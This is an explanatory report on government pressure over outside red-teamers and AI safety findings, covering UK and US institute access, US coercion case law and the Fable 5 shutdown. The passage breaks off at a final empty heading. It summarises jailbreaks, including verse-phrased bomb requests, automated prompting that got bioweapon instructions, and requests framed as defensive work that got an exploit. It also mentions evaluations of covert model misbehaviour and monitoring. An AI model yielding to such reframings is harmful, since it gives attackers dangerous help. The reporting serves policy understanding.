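# Government pressure on AI developers over outside researchers, red-teamers and published safety findings

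## How outsiders test AI models and where governments come in

Companies that build advanced AI models let outsiders test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and governments sometimes press the companies over who does the testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, to withhold new models from British government testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

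A government request to a developer about outside testing carries weight because hardly any outside testers have a right to examine a model, so they depend almost entirely on the developer's consent. An outside tester is anyone who examines a model for risks without being employed by its developer, whether an academic, a security firm, a non-profit evaluator or a government institute.

### The two government institutes

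The British testers work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of the UK's science department. The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit. By mid-2026 it had roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Star.

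Its budget is less clear. The same article gives a figure of £360 million (about $480 million) in government money but doesn't state the period it covers. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which would then be about $80 million. Both figures can be right only if the £360 million covers about six years.

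The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, a change that CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* called symbolic. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

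CAISI gained and lost a director within days in April 2026. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has also served as acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on leading models, reportedly on the administration's instruction (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

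Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. American developers first shared details of their models voluntarily under Biden. According to R&D World, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks them to give the government access up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, and it too calls the arrangement a "voluntary framework".

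Outsiders cannot check what that framework contains. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the document but disclosed neither the text nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) later declined to produce key documents about the framework for a non-profit that had sued to see them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The September request reportedly came from ONCD, which is a White House office (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

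### What testers receive and what they produce

Anyone with an account can test a released model. Academics in Italy did so by writing a request for bomb-related instructions in verse, and the model complied. New York State's testing programme, which Governor Kathy Hochul launched in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists, also works from the outside, since it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Such testing produces research papers and, in New York's case, evidence for public officials, but only after the public already has the model.

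Early access removes that delay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Roughly 50 companies and other partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, also got early access, but they mostly used Mythos to look for flaws in software, which is valuable but tests the model only incidentally. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser this way.

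A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers need a copy without the refusals to measure what it can do. OpenAI gave the British government such copies in 2025, according to CyberScoop, along with internal policy guidance and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. The prototypes let testers measure how well the safeguards work. Testers report most of their findings privately to the developer, who fixes the flaws and reports back. American government researchers, for instance, found a way to exploit two flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought harmless.

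Embedded evaluators have the most access of any outside testers, working inside the company with access close to an employee's. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations for a first round of such work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on their task, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and may talk to staff. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does as it should) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, chiefly for OpenAI's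 researchers, but will also publish its findings. OpenAI tied the programme partly to a voluntary accord with the White House, so political pressure can also lead companies to give outside testers access.

Accounts differ on how much access government testers get. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the two institutes access to training data, among other things. The New York Times wrote in 2026 that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train and create the top models. The terms may have changed, or they may vary by company and project. Because "access" can include many things, a developer can reduce it without ending it.

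### Jailbreaks, and why safeguards keep failing

Much outside testing is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers of AI models look mainly for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak works only for some requests, while a universal one works for a wide range.

A New York Times reporter described one such session at UK AISI. Four experts asked a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon, and it refused. They then had an algorithm send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually answered. A safeguard has to hold against every wording an attacker might try, and attackers can automate the search for one that works.

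Making models refuse more questions would not solve the problem, because the same knowledge is also useful to honest users. Scale AI, a company that builds model tests, worked with CAISI on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 leading models on them. FedScoop reported that the models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. A developer that made its models refuse all such questions would lose many chemists as users.

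Testing so far gives no reason to expect that models will soon resist every jailbreak. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In 2025, government testers told Anthropic of a universal jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. Still, Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies the security of AI systems, told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. OpenAI and Anthropic treat jailbreaks as faults to find and repair rather than something they can rule out. A successful jailbreak therefore does not by itself show that a model is unusually dangerous. Judging the danger also requires knowing how broad the jailbreak was, how long it took, and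 whether the answers would really help someone who meant harm.

Developers report outsiders' findings in a system card, which describes a new model's test results, risks and safeguards. Because the developer writes the card, it decides how much of an outsider's work to include. A tester may also write a separate report.

### One model, from agreement to published result

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an example of how outside testing proceeds and where a government can step in. The process starts with an agreement. UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

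Someone must then decide **who will do the testing**. A government can object to a particular expert or organisation, or rule out whole nationalities. Earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Because such a ban depends on nationality rather than employer, it would not cover Xander Davies, the American who heads UK AISI's red team.

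The next stage is **the grant of access**, which a government can ask the developer to delay, narrow or refuse. The September request applied at this stage. Washington had dropped it by 11 October, if the Telegraph's report of that day is right. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried that report through Reuters. OpenAI has said that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The AI Security Institute's own summary, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that it ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled.

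The test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and did not plant a route to a break-in, so a model had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). However, a setup error had placed the models deeper inside the network than the testers intended, and no human team was defending it. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once inside a weakly monitored network, but weaker evidence about breaking in from outside,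 and they do not measure the version with safeguards that customers use.

The last step is **publication**, where a government can delay findings, cut them or keep them to itself. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had released the model with tighter safeguards, so people could use the model before they could read what the testers had found. The prime minister saw the findings before the public did, though advance access is not interference. The institute also keeps much of its other research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

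### When a developer drops a tester

A tester with no right of access to a model cannot make the developer keep providing it. UK AISI faced this problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

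Normally a tester in that position could wait for the public release and attack the guarded version. That would reveal something about the safeguards but less about the abilities behind them, and the results would come too late to change the launch. Even this was impossible with Mythos 5.1, because only approved partners could use it. Comparing models is also harder. UK AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but it needs those companies to agree.

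Such dependence may also make a tester careful about what it publishes, though UK AISI's December report on OpenAI's models showed little sign of this. Developers also have reasons to keep good testers, as Anthropic's rebuilt safeguards suggest. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sounded confident about access in October 2026, when he confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

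### Main events to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Scale AI and the US institute announce a partnership on model tests | FedScoop |
| 2025 | The British and American institutes drop "safety" from their names | CyberScoop |
| May–August 2025 | OpenAI and UK AISI test safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | CyberScoop |
| April 2026 | UK AISI tests Anthropic's Mythos and releases findings | The Star |
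| April 2026 | CAISI gains and loses a director within days | ABC News |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order that sets up a voluntary framework for government access | R&D World |
| By 10 June 2026 | The administration reportedly tells CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models | Hsiao |
| 3 August 2026 | The White House says the testing framework is final and withholds the text | Wang |
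| August 2026 | Congress starts asking why CAISI's reports have stopped | ABC News |
| By September 2026 | The US government blocks Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals | Business Standard |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access | ITPro |
| 24 September 2026 | Politico reports the White House request to hold new models back from UK AISI | CNA |
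| September 2026 | Trump asks leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary pact | ABC News |
| After the September pact | ONCD declines to release key documents on the testing framework | The Information |
| 9 October 2026 | Trump's AI task force says developers must report security incidents | The Straits Times |
| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed its request | The Straits Times |
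| October 2026 | A British minister confirms that UK AISI is testing the latest models | The Indian Express |
| October 2026 | Scale AI publishes the first benchmark from its partnership with the renamed CAISSI | FedScoop |
| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House | ABC News |
| November 2026 | OpenAI names four outside organisations to assess its models from within | ITPro |
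| November 2026 | New York launches a state testing programme | Engadget |
| 1 December 2026 | UK AISI publishes its Zero Energy results | AI Security Institute |

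## When a government request becomes coercion

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked, but did not order, OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. Such a request is informal pressure, in which officials try to change a company's conduct by request, warning or implied penalty, without a binding legal act. Americans often call this jawboning, especially when the conduct is speech.

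Persuasion, informal pressure and formal orders differ in the means an official uses. An official who only argues that a tester is careless is using persuasion, which relies on the quality of the argument. An official who hints that a subpoena, a fine or a refused licence might follow is applying informal pressure. This works because the official has some power over the company, such as control of a licence, a contract or an investigation, and the company has to guess whether the official would use it if the company refused. A formal order binds the company, but the company can challenge it before a judge, who can ask whether the official had the power to issue it.

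Much informal government pressure is lawful. Under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, American courts forbid it only when an official coerces someone and the coercion is aimed at speech.

### A blacklist without a ban

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban books or fine booksellers. It wrote to distributors instead. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler, received at least 35 notices on official stationery listing books and magazines that the commission thought unfit for readers under 18. The commission asked for the firm's cooperation or thanked the firm in advance, and usually added that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. In one notice it promised that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". The local police had copies of the lists, and an officer usually visited soon after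 each notice to ask what Silverstein had done. He had typically stopped filling orders and returned the unsold copies to the publishers.

Four publishers sued. The state replied that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could ignore without breaking any law. Justice William Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), accepted that Silverstein was legally free to ignore the advice. But he found that Silverstein had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

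Brennan also objected that the commission bypassed the courts, where a prosecutor has to prove that a book is obscene. The commission did not have to prove anything, gave the publishers no hearing and had no judge overseeing it. The state itself conceded that several of the listed publications were not obscene. Brennan treated the lists as a prior restraint, a restriction that officials impose before the public can read something, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. He still allowed for private conversations in which a law enforcement officer is genuinely trying to help a firm obey the law.

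Justice John Harlan dissented. He thought the publishers and distributors, which were substantial businesses and presumably had competent lawyers, could have challenged the commission in court or waited for a prosecution. His point is stronger for OpenAI or Anthropic than for a Rhode Island book wholesaler, but a large company has more dealings with government that an official could disrupt. The next important case involved Lloyd's of London.

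### The insurers and the NRA

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights lobby, offered its members insurance that Lockton administered and that Chubb and Lloyd's underwrote. Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, regulated all three firms. In 2017 she began investigating an NRA-endorsed policy called Carry Guard, which unlawfully covered intentional crimes committed with a gun. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo allegedly began to use her powers against the NRA's political advocacy as well as its insurance.

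The allegations come from the NRA's complaint, which the judges had to treat as true at that stage. According to the opinion's account of them (FindLaw, 2024), Vullo told Lloyd's executives in a private meeting that she would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April 2018 she wrote to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. Lockton's chairman had already told the NRA by phone that his company would cut ties to avoid "losing [its] license". The three firms later paid fines of $7 million, $1.3 million and $5 million, and accepted limits on their NRA business that went beyond the unlawful policies.

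In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must describe conduct that the recipient could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of official reprisal meant to punish or suppress speech. The threat can be implicit. An offer of leniency can also be coercive, because the company still risks prosecution if it refuses. Vullo, a New York financial regulator, was free to criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use enforcement to punish the NRA for its advocacy, even though the NRA-endorsed insurance at issue was illegal.

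To tell persuasion from coercion, several appeals courts look at four factors:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority;
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat;
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, called the mention of consequences perhaps the most important factor. The Supreme Court called such factors "helpful guideposts", and the appeals courts agree that no single one decides a case. An official's authority is a matter of degree. For example, a New York group would react differently to a stern letter from the local federal prosecutor than to one from a school board in another state.

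The factors leave a lot to judgment. In 2022 the Second Circuit applied them to the same complaint and found no coercion, because the letters had an even-handed tone and the Lloyd's meeting looked like ordinary enforcement. The Supreme Court read the letters in light of the meeting and reached the opposite conclusion. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the factors might sometimes be useless as a guide. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* made a similar criticism of the decision as a whole.

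The NRA won this point of law but lost the case before trial. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) had predicted that the NRA would have to support its allegations with evidence at trial. Instead, in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly forbidden what they did. Earlier judgments had dealt with pressure on speakers or on those who carry other people's speech, such as a book distributor or a billboard company. Vullo had pressed insurers, which don't carry speech, and the judges found no clear rule against that in 2017 or 2018.

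The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's case a second time on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. So no court has established what Vullo said to Lloyd's. An official who did the same thing today would find it harder to argue that the law was unclear, because the Court's 2024 judgment covers pressure on a speaker's business partners.

### Where an AI developer fits

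The Second Circuit sorted the cases by whether the official had pressed the speaker, someone who carries the speaker's words, or someone who only does business with the speaker. An AI developer can be in any of these positions. It speaks for itself in a system card. If the card includes an outsider's findings, the developer also carries the outsider's speech, and an official who presses it to cut the findings is doing roughly what the Rhode Island commission did.

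A coercion claim over access is weaker. Letting a tester use an unreleased model is a business arrangement, much like insuring the NRA, so the tester would have to show that the official wanted to punish or prevent something the tester might say. Officials who wanted American agencies to see a model before British ones did could answer that they cared about the order of access, not about anyone's report.

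In her separate opinion in Vullo, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment and that enforcing the law often involves it. When officials pressure a speaker's business partner, she thought the courts' rules on retaliation might fit better than those on censorship. Under the retaliation rules, the plaintiff must show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the official's action, but the official can still win by proving they would have done the same without it. For a tester, the reasons an official gave at the time, and whether they are credible, may therefore matter more than how polite the request was.

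### Why an excluded tester struggles to sue

A federal court may never consider a tester's argument, even a good one, because the tester must first show standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that two states and five social media users had not shown standing to sue dozens of federal officials over posts about covid-19 and elections that platforms had removed or demoted.

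The officials had pressed the platforms. One of them, unhappy with Facebook, wrote: "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House staff also spoke publicly about changing antitrust law and the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The six justices in the majority did not decide whether any of this was coercion. The three dissenters reached the free speech question and sided with at least one plaintiff, according to National Review.

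The plaintiffs' main obstacle was showing causation. Each had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's own posts on it. The majority found no such "concrete link", a phrase Howe quotes in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before the officials contacted them. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest to showing a link, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before nearly all of its contacts with the officials, and those contacts had largely died down by the time she sued.

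The remedy was also a problem. The plaintiffs had sued the government, not the platforms, so the platforms would have remained free to enforce their policies, even those they had adopted under pressure.

Suppose a developer ends a red-teamer's access a week after a call from a federal official. To prove that the call was the cause, she would need to know when it took place and what was said, and only the developer and the official can tell her. The developer can point to other reasons, such as the risk of leaks or the cost of supporting testers. Even if she proved her case, a court order against further calls would not restore her access, because she never had a right to it. People who hoped to read her findings would have an even weaker case, because the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected a general "right to listen" and requires a concrete connection between listener and speaker.

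An outside tester's best precedent for suing is a footnote in Bantam Books. The commission had written only to distributors, yet the U.S. Supreme Court thought it obvious that the publishers could sue. Brennan reasoned that a distributor who drops a few titles loses too little to go to court over them, so violations might go without a remedy if publishers could not sue. A developer that drops one tester also loses little. The publishers, however, had notices that named their books and a trial court's finding that the notices had stopped sales. A tester who obtained a government email naming her might be able to sue as they did, but one who only suspected that an official had called the developer would probably fail, as the plaintiffs in Murthy did.

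Other obstacles depend on who sues whom. Someone who seeks damages for past pressure doesn't have to show that more is likely, but in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow such claims against federal officials for retaliation against speech. UK AISI could hardly bring a First Amendment claim, because the Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The developer is often best placed to sue, but it also has the most to lose from a quarrel with its regulators.

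### An order in a private letter

Export law lets the government bind a single company without publishing anything. The Commerce Department normally publishes rules about which goods and technologies need an export licence, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence. Commerce sent one to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The National Law Review (2026) called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

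Such a letter can exclude testers who live in the United States. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An Indian doctoral student on a visa at an American university could therefore need a licence to red-team a covered model on campus. The letter to Anthropic also covered the company's foreign employees. American testers can lose access too if a developer cannot or will not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

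The legal basis is open to dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter rested partly on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog pointed out that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from a foreigner. If it does not, Commerce could still restrict the export of the files that make the model run, but would have a weaker claim to control who may prompt the model, and most outside testers only prompt it.

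An "is informed" letter is legally a formal order. It cites a statute, and a company that ignores it risks penalties. But it can be nearly as hidden from outsiders as a telephone call. The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it. The public learned of the letter from Anthropic and could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Nobody had to notify the testers who lost access or give them a hearing. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on court review of agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that the agency exceeded its powers.

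A licence requirement also gives officials leverage when they make later requests. Once a company needs the Commerce Department's permission to share a model, an official can pressure it to use a different tester without stating a threat.

### Code, findings and national security

The law gives more protection to a tester who already has results, because publishing them is speech. An article that explains in prose how a safeguard fails has the same protection as other writing, and a government that tried to block its publication would face the presumption against prior restraint.

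Code is harder to classify because it both explains something and does something. In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to put certain encryption source code on the internet. A federal appeals panel held in Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999) that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that source code is protected expression, but that the government may regulate what the code does if it has a strong enough reason. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs.

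Under these precedents, a paper about a universal jailbreak is well protected, while a script that runs the jailbreak against a live model has much less protection. A jailbreak prompt falls in between because it can be plain English and still work as a tool. None of these rulings settles how a court would treat such a prompt.

A claim of national security does not automatically defeat the right to publish. In New York Times v. United States (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A trial judge did block a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design in United States v. Progressive (1979), but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Courts defer more when officials restrict dealings with foreigners. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training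 designated terrorist groups even in peaceful advocacy, and gave weight to the executive's view of the danger.

A dispute over who may use a model looks more like Holder, while a dispute over a finished report looks more like the Vietnam case. An official who wants to keep a finding from the public therefore has a better chance in court by blocking the tester's access to the model than by trying to stop the report.

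### Three invented requests

Suppose an official whose office also approves model releases sends a developer a courteous email asking it to postpone an outside laboratory's tests until after the launch. A second official asks a developer to drop a tester because the findings might reach a foreign intelligence service. A third goes on television and calls an academic reviewer a fraud, but doesn't ask the developer to do anything.

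| Factor | Polite request from the approving office | Request with a security reason | Public insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Courteous | Grave | Hostile |
| Regulatory authority | Direct | Strong if the office can call on export powers | Depends on the official's post |
| Perceived threat | Likely while a release awaits approval | Likely if a rival has just received an order | Uncertain |
| Mention of consequences | None | None, though the reason may suggest one | None |

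In June 2026, the White House made something close to a polite request. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, CNN) reported that, soon after the export order against Anthropic, the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that he did not want this arrangement in the long run.

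A developer that wanted to call a courteous government email coercion could cite Okwedy v. Molinari, a 2003 case that the Second Circuit discusses in its Vullo judgment. A New York borough president had written to a billboard company about a church's controversial sign. He used official letterhead, invoked his office and mentioned the money the company made from billboards in his borough. The judges found an implicit threat, although he had made no open one. A government office that can delay a developer's launch has less need to make such remarks to put pressure on it.

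The official's lawyers would answer that if authority were enough to make a request coercive, no regulator could ever ask for a favour, and that companies often agree because they share the concern. The email alone does prove little. The coercion claim would be much stronger if approval stalled after one developer refused and came quickly for another that agreed. The laboratory would still have to show that the official was trying to suppress its findings.

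When an official cites security, the main dispute is over the official's purpose. A tester would argue that citing security is itself a threat, because a developer that hears "national security" will think of the export powers that go with it. The tester could add that a legitimate concern does not excuse coercion, since the insurance violations in *Vullo* were real too. The government would reply that an official who fears a leak wants to protect information, not punish a point of view, and that judges are reluctant to second-guess such fears. I expect this reply to succeed in most cases, unless the security reason fits the request badly. For example, if the official objects to one critic but not to other testers who pose the same risk of leaks, security starts to look like a pretext.

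A claim based on a public insult is the weakest of these. It has some force because a powerful official who insults a reviewer lets every developer know whom to avoid, without having to contact them. Governor Andrew Cuomo's tweet calling the NRA an extremist organisation was among the facts in Vullo. But Cuomo also urged companies to reconsider their ties to the NRA, and his regulator was writing to them at the same time. An insult without a request or a penalty is criticism, which officials may voice as forcefully as they like. If the government later cancels a contract or presses the developer to drop the reviewer, the insult becomes more useful to the reviewer as evidence of a motive to retaliate.

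### When an agency keeps its own findings back

None of these tests applies when a government agency declines to publish what its own staff found. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing other people's speech, but the Free Speech Clause does not apply when officials are "engaging in their own expressive conduct", according to the opinion on FindLaw. CAISI's silence about leading models is therefore not censorship in the legal sense, even if the White House ordered it.

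People who want the findings have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material and trade secrets, or hope that Congress demands them. But if officials pressed an independent laboratory to withhold its own report, they would be suppressing someone else's speech, and the rules from Bantam Books and Vullo would apply again.

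## Objections to the outside expert a developer chose

When officials call a model unsafe, its developer may ask an outside expert to check the claim, and officials may then object to the expert. In June 2026 Anthropic showed a report about its Fable 5 model to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. The news outlet Axios then wrote that the Trump administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". A Fortune article suggested that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have helped bring about the export order against the company. The order of events makes this unlikely, but the "radical Democrat" remark still matters to any developer choosing a reviewer.

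### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of its restricted model Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable's safeguards redirect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrow jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry.

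Within days, Amazon researchers worded their requests as ordinary defensive work and got Fable to find software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also provided an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company about the problem, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

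Accounts differ on why Amazon ran the test. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a reporter who attributed the test to Amazon's regular testing. If Politico's source is right, officials had picked their own tester before anyone objected to the one Anthropic chose.

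On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, spoke to White House officials by phone about another matter. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the jailbreak and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. The Financial Times, which thezvi also quotes, dated Jassy's conversation with officials to 12 June and reported that he had raised broad concerns about advanced models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

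An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that day on President Trump's instructions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

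Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. The licence requirement covered every foreign national, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. When Amodei told him on a call that the order meant "we can't have the model out", Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to people familiar with the call who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

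### Whether Anthropic refused

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, published the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had declined, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anonymous officials gave similar accounts. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's statement and people close to the company contradict these accounts on several points.

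| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the talks | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company, starting early on Friday | The government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline |
| The demand | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down |
| The evidence | "Proof", because the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings | Only spoken evidence, and no specific details in the letter |
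| The danger | A bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon has to be serious | A narrow flaw that exposed minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find |
| The response | Amodei refused | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

A senior White House official made the claim about the NSA to Politico, and We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, repeated it. A different official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Sacks gave his account under his own name, but it is also second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside government.

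Some of these statements are compatible. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it knew something about the flaw. Its complaint about missing details probably meant that officials hadn't explained why they thought the flaw was so dangerous. No one claims that Anthropic took the models down before the letter came, so Sacks is right that the company did not do what officials wanted in time. Whether this was a refusal depends on what Amodei said on the calls and whether officials would have accepted a repair that took longer than an afternoon.

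### What Moussouris concluded

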